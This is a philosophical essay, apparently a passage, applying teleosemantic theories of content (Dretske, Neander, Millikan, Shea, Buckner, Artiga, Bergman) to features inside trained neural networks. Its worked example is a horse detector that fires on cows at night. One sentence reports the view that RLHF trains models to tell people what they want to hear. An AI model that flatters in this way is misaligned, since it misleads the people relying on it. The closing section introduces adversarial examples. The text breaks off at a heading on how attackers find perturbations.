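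The fence feature does not change. Connecting it to the score would help with the horse photograph exactly as much as it would hurt with the cow photograph, so its outgoing weight stays at zero and the feature cannot affect the loss. The cow feature's weights change in mirror image to the horse feature's, so the same cancellation happens at every later step. When training ends, the fence feature still fires on fences as reliably as the horse feature fires on horses, but its firing never helped the classifier. The Brains Blog's *Rethinking Biological Functions* gives a similar example from biology. Active neurons produce heat, but the heat is incidental to their function of transmitting signals.

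The same calculation applies to the cow at night. Suppose this photograph was in the training set with the correct label, and that it activates the horse pattern at half strength and neither of the other patterns. The classifier gives "horse" a probability of 0.55, so the photograph lowers the horse feature's incoming weight by 0.55 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.11. The weight still rises by 0.05 overall because the feature fired on the horse, despite its firing on the cow. If someone had mislabelled the cow as a horse, the photograph would have raised the weight by 0.09, and firing on such cows would have helped strengthen the feature. If the training set had no such photograph, this calculation would give no evidence about whether training selected the feature for firing on such cows.

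A developer who kept complete records could add up these contributions over all of training. For a large network, the totals would be only a rough guide, because each change to the weights alters the gradients at later steps.

### One network and no offspring

Natural selection requires a population in which organisms vary and those with useful traits leave more offspring. Ordinary training involves only one network, which has no offspring. The horse feature formed as a program changed that network's weights.

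In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) discuss another difference between natural selection and training, which they consider the crucial one: mutations are random, while gradient descent moves weights in the direction of lower loss. They reply that both are optimisation processes, and that both create a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. This seems to answer the worry about direction, since a trait would not lose its function if we learned that the mutation behind it was less random than we thought. But it doesn't identify a population in training for selection to act on.

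*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) finds a selection process inside the network. The randomly initialised weights provide the variation, and gradient descent amplifies the patterns that reduce error and diminishes the others. This account fits the horse feature better than the fence feature, which gradient descent did not diminish. Both features survived training, so we can't tell from survival alone which of them has a function.

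The philosopher Justin Garson's version of the selected-effects theory allows selection without reproduction. An item can get its function from differential retention, as when some connections between brain cells outlast others because of what they do. Many training programs come closer to this than the example above, because they include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

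w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η ∂L/∂w

If ηλ is 0.01, the fence feature's incoming weight falls from 1 to 0.37 in 100 steps, because it receives no credit to offset the shrinkage. The horse feature's weights do receive credit, so they can persist. The features of one network are therefore a population undergoing differential retention in a fairly literal sense.

A thing can persist because of an effect and still not have that effect as its function. Butlin repeats Christopher Boorse's example of a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. Few people would say that poisoning repairers is the leak's function. Nicholas Shea avoids such cases by listing the processes that can stabilise a behaviour: natural selection, contribution to the persistence of an individual organism or system, and learning from feedback. He calls the resulting functions task functions.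 According to Butlin, Shea includes learning because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that can bring about outcomes robustly. Training a classifier on labels looks like a clear case of learning from feedback, and Shea's account does not require the network to have rivals or descendants, so it is the easiest of these replies to apply to a single network.

Selection can also act on a real population of networks, since developers often train several versions of a model and release the one that performs best. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, say that AI systems arguably undergo selection at least as much as other human artefacts do, because people make so many choices in designing them. They add that learning may be sufficient without selection. Choosing between finished models explains a particular feature only if the models differ in that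 feature. If all twenty candidates have a horse feature, picking the best one does not select for it.

Wu (2026) objects more generally, in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, that teleosemantics explains content only in systems already organised to represent things. Dretske's theory, for instance, relies on a period of learning, but Wu argues that a system can learn to respond to an indicator only if it already has the right causal architecture. In a classifier, people supply that architecture along with the loss and the labels. But the calculation that credited the horse feature used only activations, weights and labels, and did not assume that the feature represented anything. Wu also separates the question of how representation originates from the question of what a given state represents, and whether the horse feature misrepresents the cow depends only on the second.

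### Pretraining or fine-tuning

Many language models go through more than one kind of training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text, and the loss depends on the probability it gave to the token that followed. Some developers then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rank the model's responses, a second network learns to predict those rankings, and developers use its scores to adjust the model's weights further.

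*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* argues that these stages can give a model different tasks. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, hardly anyone hears the news, and a language model still answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital. That answer is correct if the model's task is to predict text, because most people still write "Warsaw", but wrong if its task is to answer truthfully.

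Pretraining does not correct a false statement if it is the likely continuation of the text. In RLHF, people may mark an answer down because it is false, so its falsity helps to explain how the weights change. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue similarly that RLHF can give a model the function of producing true statements, because the raters' instructions often include honesty. Both arguments depend on raters being able to recognise the truth. Goldstein and Levinstein describe RLHF as training models to tell people what they want to hear.

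The choice of stage also affects how we should interpret experiments. Chen and colleagues trained probes to find directions for latitude and longitude in two language models. When they pushed a city's activation away from its true coordinates, the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing it closer helped only slightly. The experimenters scored the answers against real geography, but as *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* points out, neither model had undergone RLHF. Given that training history, success should have been measured by how probable each answer was as a continuation of the text. The paper proposes editing the activations to match real geography more closely, editing them separately to match patterns of word use, and comparing the results. The results could differ where, for instance, "Australia"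 occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", its capital.

Pretraining and fine-tuning can have selected a feature for different functions only if both acted on it. If a neuron never fired during fine-tuning, the gradient for its incoming weights was always zero, so any function it has comes from pretraining. If fine-tuning strengthened or maintained the feature, then fine-tuning is part of why the feature is there. Biologists face the same choice between earlier and later selection when natural selection first favours a trait for one effect and later maintains it for another. Since the question is why the feature is still present, it seems reasonable to give more weight to recent training, provided that credit reached the feature.

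### The network or the part

A network and its parts can have different functions. Researchers trained Othello-GPT, a small language model, to predict the next move in the board game Othello. They gave it lists of moves, but not the rules or a picture of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes could still classify each square as black, white or blank from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. Editing these activations also changed the model's predictions in the expected way. Training didn't score the model on the state of the board, but if keeping track of the board improved its predictions, training selected the weights that did so.

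Goldstein and Levinstein assign functions to configurations of weights according to their role in lowering the loss. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from the ultimate functions it performs by doing so. They suggest that Othello-GPT has the ultimate function of predicting legal moves, though more tentatively than in the case of RLHF. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies a consumer-based theory to an algorithm that turns words into lists of numbers, called embeddings. Mallory gives an embedding and its features separate contents, and argues that embeddings describe facts about the contexts in which words appear.

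We start with the whole network because the loss measures only its output, so a part can succeed or fail in training only through its effect on that output. But if we stopped there, every useful feature would have the function of lowering the loss, and none would have a more specific function that it could fail to perform. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) illustrates the problem with a bank that asks a financial adviser to choose loans that will improve its finances. His choices turn out well, but when the bank asks what he looks for in an application, he replies that he looks for loans that will improve its finances. He has told the bank why he looks for a certain property, but not what the property is.

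A feature and the network can also differ in whether they are correct on a given input. The horse feature might fire on a horse, as it should, while a later layer makes the network answer "cow". It therefore makes sense to define success by the network's task, and a feature's function as the effect by which it contributed to that success. Similarly, the heart's function is to pump blood because that is how it contributes to an animal's survival.

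### The loss or the designers' intentions

People usually explain what a tool is for by what its makers intended. Such functions may count as selected effects. *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson, 2020) describes how Goblot, a French philosopher, took selection to include intelligent design as well as natural selection.

Cappelen and Dever list three possible sources of an AI system's purpose: the designers' intentions, something equivalent to the system's own survival, and the goals of the combined system of people and AI. They propose choosing whichever would give interpreters the most knowledge, without endorsing any of the three. Choosing this way would make the function depend partly on the interpreter again, which the appeal to history was supposed to avoid.

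Developers' intentions seldom extend to individual features. Nobody at Google intended InceptionV1 to develop curve detectors, so a curve detector can't be judged by whether it does what its developers intended. Intentions do explain a great deal about the network as a whole, including why its developers chose its labels and loss, and they match how customers judge a faulty product.

The designers' intentions and the loss conflict when the training data are wrong. Suppose the designers want a horse detector, but the people labelling photographs mark every mule as a horse. Gradient descent will then strengthen features that fire on mules, because this lowers the loss, even though the designers would call it an error. To identify the effect that explains why the feature is there, we should therefore follow the labels. The designers' intention helps to explain which features survive when they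 act on it, for example by correcting the mule labels and training the network again.

In another of Cappelen and Dever's examples, the loss comes to specify what a program should detect more precisely than its designer can. A bank's program predicts which borrowers will default. Its programmer starts scoring it by how much money each mistake costs, and it begins to make more mistakes overall while losing the bank less money. It has become a worse detector of defaults, but Cappelen and Dever suggest that it now detects costly defaults instead, so its "yes" and "no" have changed their meaning. The programmer intended this change, so intention and loss still agree. In a later version, the only feedback is the overall state of the bank's finances, and the programmer no longer knows what property the program detects. The intention to improve the bank's finances can't identify that property. A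 record of which responses improved the score would be much more useful for that purpose.

### Features and networks with unusual histories

Some features may respond as they do purely by chance. Suppose a neuron happens to fire on horses when its weights are still random, and its incoming weights never change. If later layers never use it, the neuron has no function, just like the fence feature. But training may adjust the outgoing weights so that later layers do use it. Dretske's theory was made for this kind of case. In Butlin's example, a bird already has a visual state that occurs when red pellets are in front of it. The bird pecks at some, finds them palatable, and learns to peck whenever it is in that state. Learning connected this existing state to pecking because the state occurred when red pellets were present. On Dretske's view, the state thereby comes to represent them. By the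 same reasoning, the neuron can acquire a function without any change to its own response.

The harder case is a neuron that helps the network although its incoming and outgoing weights never change from their random initial values. Under plain gradient descent, this can happen if the derivatives are always zero, and then no update explains why the neuron is there. A selected-effect function depends on what actually happened in training, so it is not enough that training would have changed the neuron if it had been harmful. With weight decay, however, a non-zero weight can stay constant only if gradient updates offset the shrinkage at every step, so its constancy is evidence that training maintained it.

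A more familiar difficulty arises if a whole network is duplicated by chance. Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person, now known as Swampman. Swampman behaves as the person would but has no history of selection or learning. Similarly, a random number generator could happen to produce every weight of a trained classifier. The two classifiers would give the same outputs, but only the trained one's features would have selected-effect functions. If the same feature fired on a cow at night in both classifiers, only the trained one's feature could be misrepresenting its input.

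According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman would have no settled content at first, but says he would acquire it by interacting with his surroundings and learning from feedback. Butlin similarly argues that agency requires a history. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post, considers a version of teleosemantics on which Swampman's thoughts have meaning immediately, because they are well explained as optimised to match the world, much as a chess grandmaster's moves are well explained by a desire to win. The post also discusses the objection that nothing has optimised Swampman's thoughts. The goal-contribution account of function, described by The Brains Blog, also requires no history, because it defines a part's function by what the part now contributes to an organism's goals. This account could give a copied classifier's features functions at once, but someone would have to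 say what the classifier's goals are, so we would need another source for the measure of success.

When a company copies a trained network to another computer, the copy shares the original's history, because it has its weights as a result of training having selected them in the original. Butlin considers a case where only the behaviour is copied, in which a system learns from labelled examples to mimic another system that learned from reward. The two can respond identically, but he argues that they have different standards of success because different processes shaped them. So the weights alone don't determine the functions of a network's features, and an investigator who has downloaded a network without its training records may be unable to establish those functions.

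A feature keeps the function that training selected it for after the network's weights are frozen. Butlin argues that a system trained by reward remains an agent when it can no longer learn, because its outputs still result from the earlier learning. Likewise, the horse feature has its weights because firing on horses lowered the loss, and this remains true after the last update. Most deployed networks spend much of their time with frozen weights, so a theory that denied their features functions in that state would have little use.

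Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a frozen language model can also gain temporary functions. A large model can often produce the numerical codes for colours after seeing a prompt with several examples of other colour names and their codes. Coelho Mollo and Millière count this as learning, citing research that found it functionally equivalent to gradient descent. They conclude that the examples set a standard that the model can fail to meet. But the examples in a prompt usually show correct answers without responding to any mistake the model has made, so whether they give the model a new function depends on how broadly we define feedback.

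A frozen feature can acquire a lasting function if developers train a new component to use it. Suppose they keep the horse classifier's features fixed and train a new final layer to open a gate for horses and cows. If the new training set includes cows at night, the feature's firing on them may help explain why the new layer relies on it. In the original classifier, the same firing may have raised the loss whenever it occurred. The investigator must therefore establish how the current consumer came to rely on the feature, even if none of the feature's own weights has changed.

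## Deriving a content from the function

Knowing why training kept a feature does not tell us what the feature represents, because most functions have more than one accurate description. Philosophers have argued about this mainly with the example of a frog. *Rana pipiens* snaps its tongue at small, dark, moving objects, which in the wild are often flies. Some state in the frog's brain links the sight of the object to the snap. But the frog also snaps at pellets from an air gun. The brain state misrepresents the pellet if it means *fly*, but not if it means *small, dark, moving thing*. Natural selection favoured the state because it helped frogs catch flies, and it did that by responding to small, dark, moving things, so both descriptions of its function are true.

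Several philosophers have proposed rules for choosing between such descriptions. Their rules give different results for the pellet and, for the same reasons, for the cow at night.

### Rules based on what sets off the state

On Dretske's theory, content depends on what a state has the function of indicating. With N for the occurrence of the state and F for a property of the surroundings, his original, strict definition of indication requires that

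P(F | N) = 1

during recruitment, the period in which learning or selection gave the state its control over behaviour. Ancestral frogs presumably snapped at some drifting specks of dirt, so the state did not always accompany flies. It did always accompany small, dark, moving things. On the strict rule the state therefore represents those, and the pellet is not an error.

When two conditions have always occurred together, history may not settle which one a state has the function of indicating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Dretske's example of ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them toward magnetic north, which in their waters leads down to sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their death. This is an error if the magnets have the function of indicating the sediment, but not if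 they have the function of indicating the local direction of magnetic north. Throughout the bacteria's evolution, magnetic north led to the sediment, so their history fits both functions.

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues that Dretske's theory faces a dilemma. If indication requires perfect correlation, a state can be wrong only outside the environment in which learning recruited it. But learners make mistakes throughout training, and experts go on improving for decades. If indication requires only some correlation, mistakes during training become possible, but too many properties qualify as the content. The state that makes a bird peck might correlate to different degrees with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark specks, and each of these also correlates with getting a meal. The weaker requirement therefore doesn't give the frog's state a single content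 or determine whether the state misrepresents the pellet. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, had already concluded that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails in a way that points toward a better theory.

Karen Neander also starts from what causes a state, but she relies on the response that selection favoured rather than on correlation. On her rule, a sensory state represents C if selection favoured the system that produces the state because it did so in response to C. A frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement. It doesn't respond to whether an object is nutritious, and selection can't have favoured a response that no frog ever had. So the state means *small, dark, moving thing*, and it is again not in error when a pellet causes it. The state can still misrepresent. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a structure deep in the brain,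 will try to catch an experimenter's hand, which is neither small nor dark.

The frog's visual system also responds to the light that objects reflect into its eyes, so Neander needs a second condition to exclude the light from the content. She points out that the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round. In a classifier, this condition would favour the outline of an animal over the pixel pattern through which the network detects that outline.

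### Rules based on what the consumer needs

Ruth Millikan looks instead at the system that uses the state, which she calls the consumer. In the frog, the consumer is the mechanism that aims and fires the tongue, and its job is to supply food. She takes the state's content to be the condition that explains how the consumer did its job in the past. Catching a small, dark thing helped a frog only if the thing was food, so the state means *frog food* and misrepresents the pellet.

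Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) gives the general form of such a rule. If a consumer responds to a state R with behaviour B, and the purpose of B is to achieve an end E, then R represents whatever condition C ensures that B will achieve E. Vervet monkeys, for example, look up when they hear the alarm call for eagles. Papineau supposes that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of these calls. The call still means *eagle*, because looking up helped monkeys survive only when there was an eagle, and was otherwise wasted effort. Similarly, the function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, even though nearly all of them die without doing so.

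A common objection to deriving content from what consumers need is that they need too much. A fly does a frog no good if it carries a deadly infection or if a crow is standing nearby, so the content might have to be *frog food that is not infected, with no crow nearby*, and so on. One reply excludes any condition that is just as necessary when the state is absent, such as oxygen in the air, but this still leaves in the condition that the fly is not infected. Millikan answers that a condition can be part of the content only if the producer can also pick up signs of it, and the frog's eyes pick up no sign of infection.

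Papineau answers by giving each part its own specific function. A heart that pumps has performed its function even if the lungs fail, and a prey-catching system that catches a flying insect has performed its function even if the stomach fails. He concludes that the state means *flying insect*. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, doubts that this is enough. The frog has no other system for avoiding poisonous insects, so on Papineau's reasoning the content might have to be *non-poisonous flying insect*. On all these contents, though, the state misrepresents the pellet.

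Neander finds that verdict strange, since the frog's visual system is working as designed. Papineau replies that a healthy part can fail because its surroundings are unhelpful. His reply seems right for networks too. A computer rarely gets a network's arithmetic wrong, so features would hardly ever misrepresent if a part that works as designed could never err.

Paul Pietroski invented a species called the kimu to show that consumer-based rules can go wrong. The kimu's predators, the snorf, hunt in the valleys at dawn. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that red things trigger, along with an urge to approach those things. These kimu climb hills each morning to see the sunrise, and so escape the snorf. On Millikan's rule, the state represents the absence of snorf, even though a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would approach a red flag surrounded by them. Pietroski thinks the state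 obviously represents red.

Papineau answers that it depends on what else the state does. If the state only makes the kimu climb, it is reasonable to read it as *no snorf here*. If it also helps them find apples and avoid blood, redness may be the condition that explains all these successes. Similarly, if a feature that fires on red patches serves only a network's "fire engine" output, Papineau's rule gives it a content about fire engines. If later layers also use it to recognise strawberries and stop signs, its content may well be *red*. An investigator therefore needs to find all of a feature's consumers before applying the rule.

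Nicholas Shea's rule suits highly interconnected networks because it does not require a clean division between producer and consumer. Shea asks which correlations between a system's internal states and its surroundings directly explain how the system achieves its task functions, the outcomes that learning or selection has stabilised. The correlation between the frog's state and small, dark, moving things helps explain how frogs feed themselves, but only because such things are often food. The correlation with food explains it directly. On this reading of Shea's rule, the state represents food and misrepresents the pellet.

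### A rule based on further learning

Buckner developed his own, forward-looking proposal for systems that learn by predicting their own input, such as Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers's model of the hippocampus. Their network takes in the current state of a sensory stream, predicts the next state, and compares its prediction with what arrives. Backpropagation adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The middle layer has fewer units than the input, so the network can't memorise every pattern. It has to separate patterns that lead to different outcomes and merge patterns that lead to the same one. Its internal states gradually come to track clusters of properties that reliably occur together. In an animal's surroundings, these clusters are mostly natural kinds, such as cats or ducks.

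According to Buckner, the content of a state in a given environment is the property that the state would come to indicate better if properly working error correction revised it. His example is his three-year-old daughter, who saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a "big kitty". She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, but Buckner says that her representation still meant *cat*, because she would predictably learn from such mistakes to separate the two.

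The frog's state has no content of this kind. The frog doesn't learn from pellets and will go on snapping at them indefinitely, so its state would not come to indicate any property better. Buckner allows that the state may have a simpler kind of content that comes from evolution.

The rule is attractive partly because it suggests experiments. Ravens hide food differently when another raven is watching, but sceptics argued that they might represent only the other bird's line of gaze, not that it can see. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner trained ravens to use a peephole to spy on a person hiding food, and then to steal the food. Later each raven hid its own food near an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. The ravens behaved as they did when another bird could see them, even though there was no bird in sight whose gaze they could follow. Buckner argues that we should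 expect this result if ravens represent *seeing*, but not if they represent only *line of gaze*, though some sceptics remain unconvinced. The equivalent experiment on a feature would be to continue training the network with corrected examples and observe which property the feature's firing comes to follow.

### One feature and 1,000 images

The same rules apply to the horse feature. Suppose that near the end of training it responds to the 1,000 training images as follows (the figures are invented).

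| Images | Number | Feature fires on |
|---|---|---|
| Horses | 400 | 380 |
| Daytime images without a horse | 590 | 10 |
| Cows at night | 10 | 10 |

Suppose also that all 400 images on which the feature fires contain something with a horse-shaped outline. The precision of a proposed content is the share of firings for which it is true. For *horse* the precision is 380/400, or 0.95. For *horse or cow at night* it is 390/400, or 0.975, and for *horse-shaped outline* it is 1.0.

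Broadening a content never lowers its precision, because the broader content is true of every image that the narrower one is true of. An investigator who chose the content with the highest precision would choose the outline and conclude that none of the 400 firings was a mistake. Mutual information can be higher for a narrower content, but here it is also higher for *horse or cow at night* (0.78 bits) than for *horse* (0.73 bits).

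These measures don't account for whether each firing helped the network. Suppose that later layers use the feature only to raise the probability of "horse". Firing then gives a lower loss than staying silent on images labelled "horse", and a higher loss on all other images. So the 380 firings on horses lowered the loss, and the 10 firings on daytime images without a horse raised it. The effect of the firings on cows at night depends on how people labelled those images.

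### Penalised, absent or rewarded

If the labels on the ten cows at night were correct, training penalised the feature for firing on them. If cows at night were absent from training, the training set had 990 images, the feature fired on 390 of them, and researchers discovered its response to cows at night only after training. If the labellers misread the dark photographs and marked all ten cows "horse", training rewarded the feature for firing on them.

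Bergman takes a comparison from Manolo Martínez that helps to separate these histories. Contents close to what sets off a state, such as *small, dark, moving thing*, have the highest precision, which is the probability that the state is true when it occurs. Contents closer to the benefit, such as *frog food*, give the highest expected benefit when the state is true. We can estimate this expected benefit for the horse feature by scoring each firing +1 if it lowered the loss and −1 if it raised it, then averaging the scores over the firings for which the content is true. This is a simplification, since some firings change the loss much more than others.

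| Cows at night in training | Proposed content | Precision | True firings that lowered the loss | True firings that raised it | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised | Horse | 0.95 | 380 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Penalised | Horse or cow at night | 0.975 | 380 | 10 | 0.95 |
| Penalised | Horse-shaped outline | 1.00 | 380 | 20 | 0.90 |
| Absent | Horse | 0.97 | 380 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Absent | Horse or cow at night | 0.97 | 380 | 0 | 1.00 |
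| Absent | Horse-shaped outline | 1.00 | 380 | 10 | 0.95 |
| Rewarded | Horse | 0.95 | 380 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Rewarded | Horse or cow at night | 0.975 | 390 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Rewarded | Horse-shaped outline | 1.00 | 390 | 10 | 0.95 |

If training penalised the feature for firing on cows at night, including those cows in its content raises the precision but lowers the average benefit. If training rewarded it for firing on them, including them raises the precision without lowering the average benefit. If training contained no cows at night, *horse* and *horse or cow at night* have the same precision and the same average benefit. Precision alone cannot distinguish the first two cases, because the feature fired on the same images in both.

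The following shows whether, under each rule, the feature is in error when it fires on a cow at night, with the frog's pellet for comparison.

| Rule | Pellet | Penalised | Absent | Rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske, strict indication | No error | No error | No error | No error |
| Dretske, weaker indication | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Neander | No error | No error | No error | No error |
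| Millikan | Error | Error | Error, if we exclude contrived contents | No error |
| Shea | Error | Error | Error, if we exclude contrived contents | No error |
| Buckner | No forward-looking content | Error, if learning continues | Depends on later training | No error, if learning continues with the same labels |

The strict version of Dretske's rule always selects the outline, the only content with a precision of 1.0. Under this version, even the ten daytime misfirings don't qualify as mistakes, which is the first half of Buckner's dilemma. The weaker version allows all three contents, which is the second half. Neander's rule selects the outline because the earlier layers respond to it. Those layers don't respond separately to whether the outline belongs to a horse, so training can't have selected them for doing so.

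Millikan and Shea derive the content from what made "horse" the right output. In the penalised history, that was the presence of a horse. The correlation with horses has the lowest precision of the three, but it is the one that directly explains the network's success, because the outline helped only when it belonged to a horse. In the rewarded history, "horse" was also the right output for cows at night, so the content has to include them.

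Changing the labels on the cows doesn't change the result of either Neander's rule or Dretske's. Both are therefore poorly suited to deciding whether a feature is wrong, because the labels helped determine which features training kept. Neander's rule is still useful for predicting when the feature will fire, but Millikan's or Shea's is better for finding out when the firing will mislead later layers.

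A single wrong label would not change the feature's content. Papineau describes a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream, unaware that it has dried up, and finds a pool on the way. The monkey gets water, but its belief was false and it succeeded only by luck. Similarly, if a labeller mistakenly marked one cow "horse", the feature's firing on that cow would have lowered the loss by luck. If labellers marked every cow at night "horse", the reduction in loss was systematic and helps to explain why the feature responds as it does. No exact number of such labels separates luck from function, but mislabelling ten cows out of ten is very different from mislabelling one.

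Some philosophers would still call the feature wrong in the rewarded history. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that a theory of content should allow for states that are wrong in the same way every time. For example, perhaps nothing is really coloured and everyone's colour experience is always mistaken. Theories such as Dretske's and Millikan's have difficulty allowing for this. By the same argument, the feature might mean *horse* and be wrong about every cow at night, however often training rewarded it.

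Her argument is less persuasive for a network than for colour. People have a reason to think their experience represents objects as red, because objects look red to them. The reason for thinking the feature means only *horse* is that a researcher named it after the images that most often activate it. In the rewarded history, the training evidence that supports *horse* also supports including cows at night. So it seems better to say that the feature's content includes them and that the mistake is in the labels.

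### Objections to the forward-looking rule

Buckner deliberately excludes networks trained on labels, because the person who supplied the labels, not the network, detects their errors. His verdicts in the table therefore extend the rule beyond its intended use. The rule better fits a network that learns from video by predicting the next frame. If such a network mistook a cow at night for a horse, the cow would eventually move or turn its head in a way that a horse would not. The resulting prediction error could correct the feature without anyone's help.

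Even for these systems, the rule can look circular, because Buckner defines content by the effect of correcting errors, and an error is apparently a failure to match the content. The rule also seems to make a present mistake depend on events that haven't happened yet. He answers both objections by explaining how the system calculates its errors. Someone who mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck expects quacking and feathers. When these don't appear, the prediction fails, and learning can adjust the representation. Detecting the error only requires comparing current expectations with current input, not knowing the final content or the future.

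Another worry is that any revision would count as an improvement simply because it happened. Buckner replies that a bad revision causes further prediction errors, so it tends not to last. Only revisions that stably reduce error determine the content. A reviewer asked why the child's "kitty" representation might not be revised to mean *tiger* instead. Buckner accepts that it could be, but says the content depends on which revision is overwhelmingly more likely in her environment. He also allows that her representation might split in two.

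This makes a feature's content depend heavily on its future environment. Two identical copies of a network might continue to learn on different farms. On one farm, the feature's response to cows at night leads to prediction errors. On the other, horses and cows behave so similarly at night that the response never leads to errors. By Buckner's rule, the feature could already have different contents in the two copies, before either has learned anything new. That is hard to accept if we want the content to explain what the feature is doing now, since the copies have the same weights, activations and history.

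The rule also has an awkward consequence for networks that no longer learn, because it implies that their features have no forward-looking content. Buckner holds that we should not attribute a content that goes beyond what an agent could learn to discriminate. If an agent can't improve even when it has strong evidence of its mistakes, he thinks we have attributed the wrong content to it. Like the frog, a network can't learn from its mistakes once developers freeze its weights. Its horse feature will respond to the same images in the same way however many times it is wrong.

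A defender of the forward-looking rule could reply that it should consider what would happen if developers resumed training. But the capacity to learn would then belong to the network and its training program together, and the feature's content could depend on which new data the developers chose. If we leave out the training program, the feature loses its forward-looking content when training stops and regains it when training resumes, even though its response to every image is the same just before and just after each change. A function based on past training has neither problem, so the backward-looking rules are more useful for a frozen network.

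### When more than one content fits

If no cow at night appeared in training, *horse* and *horse or cow at night* both fit every firing that lowered the loss. This alone is not a serious problem for Millikan or Shea. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, points out that any content can be extended this way, since *mosquito or flying pig* is true whenever *mosquito* is. He thinks it unfair to demand a special solution from theories of content, because every theory that generalises from past cases needs some way to exclude such contrived properties. In this case, cows at night played no part in the feature's success, so adding them to the content is just as contrived.

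A broad property that isn't contrived, such as *horse-shaped outline*, is harder to exclude. In the example, only the ten daytime misfirings count against it. Without those ten images and the cows at night, the feature fires on 380 horses and nothing else, so *horse* and *horse-shaped outline* both have a precision of 1.0 and an average benefit of 1.00. To find out whether the difference between the two properties mattered in training, an investigator should therefore look for images that have the outline but no horse, whether or not they show cows.

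Artiga proposes a way to choose even when there are no such images. He starts from Millikan's rule, which already excludes the steps between an object and the state it sets off. When a dragonfly attacks a mosquito, for example, the rule excludes the pattern of light on the dragonfly's eye, because that pattern doesn't explain why the attack succeeds. But many of the mosquito's properties do help to explain the success: it is small, it flies, it is nutritious and it isn't poisonous. Artiga takes the content to be whichever of these properties best explains why the others occur together.

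He compares the case to cystic fibrosis, which can cause both inflamed lungs and male infertility. The disease explains why the two symptoms occur together, but neither symptom explains the disease. In the same way, being a mosquito explains why something is small, winged and nutritious, while being small explains none of the other properties. So the dragonfly's state means *mosquito*. A toad that snaps at a pellet similarly misrepresents it as a fly.

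Being a horse explains why an animal has a horse-shaped outline, a mane and hooves, whereas the outline does not explain the mane. Artiga's rule therefore selects *horse* even when the training images never separated a horse from its outline. The rule also gives a sensible answer in the rewarded history, where the feature's content would be *horse or cow at night*. Artiga accepts a slightly disjunctive content for the dragonfly's state too, because dragonflies eat aphids and leafhoppers as well as mosquitoes, and being one of these insects doesn't explain being another.

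The rule works best when one underlying property produces the others. In a collection of animal photographs, properties can also occur together because of how someone chose the pictures, and then nothing about the animals explains the combination. It is also unclear why a feature should represent the property that explains the rest rather than the one the network detects. Artiga answers that such contents make sense of behaviour and match scientists' descriptions. Biologists say that bees collect water, not a liquid that evaporates and cools the hive. But Neander also claims to follow scientific practice, and she reaches the opposite conclusion about the frog.

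Bergman takes this kind of disagreement as evidence that there is no single right answer. Philosophers disagree both about which rule is correct and about which content a correct rule should give the frog's state, so they have no agreed result to test the rules against. He thinks the best explanation is that the state has several contents. The range is limited, since nobody suggests that the frog represents distant helicopters. A state whose content is indeterminate in this way can still be useful. If frogs could talk, a hungry frog that heard a sentence indeterminate between "there is a fly over there" and "there is a small, dark, moving thing over there" would still know where to aim.

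Bergman originally compared this indeterminacy to the vagueness of words like "tall". *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman, 2024) largely drops the comparison, because a vague word has no definite list of precise meanings, while a theory of content can list the candidates for a given state. Bergman now treats each candidate as a separate standard that the state can meet or fail to meet, so a state can misrepresent in some respects but not others, and to different degrees. For example, when the horse feature fires on a cow at night, it represents the outline correctly but misrepresents the animal.

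Artiga objects that scientists normally assume a state has one content, even when they disagree about what it is. Bergman suggests that naming one content is a convenient shorthand, and that the choice depends on what a scientist wants to explain. Someone studying how frogs process images will prefer *small, dark, moving thing*, and someone studying how frogs survive will prefer *insect*. This suggestion fits the horse feature well, because *horse-shaped outline* predicts which images will activate it and *horse* predicts when its firing will improve the output.

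But accepting several contents does not make the three histories equivalent. By the standard that explains the network's success, firing on cows at night is wrong if training penalised it and correct if training rewarded it. An investigator who accepts Bergman's view should therefore say which standard a verdict relies on. This is unnecessary when a firing is wrong on every content considered here, as when the feature fires on a photograph of an empty field with no animal or horse-shaped outline.

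## Adversarial examples

A horse feature may fire on a cow at night because the cow looks a little like a horse, but it may also fire on a clear daytime photograph of a cow because someone has altered the pixels. Such a photograph is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to change a network's output. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes a well-known case in which a network labelled a picture of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3 percent confidence after researchers made changes to it that people could not see.

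The altered pixels in an adversarial example may contain a pattern that people can't see and that went with the right answer throughout training, so the feature's response may not be a mistake, though it looks like one. An investigator has to find out what the alteration added to the image before calling the feature wrong.

### How attackers find a perturbation

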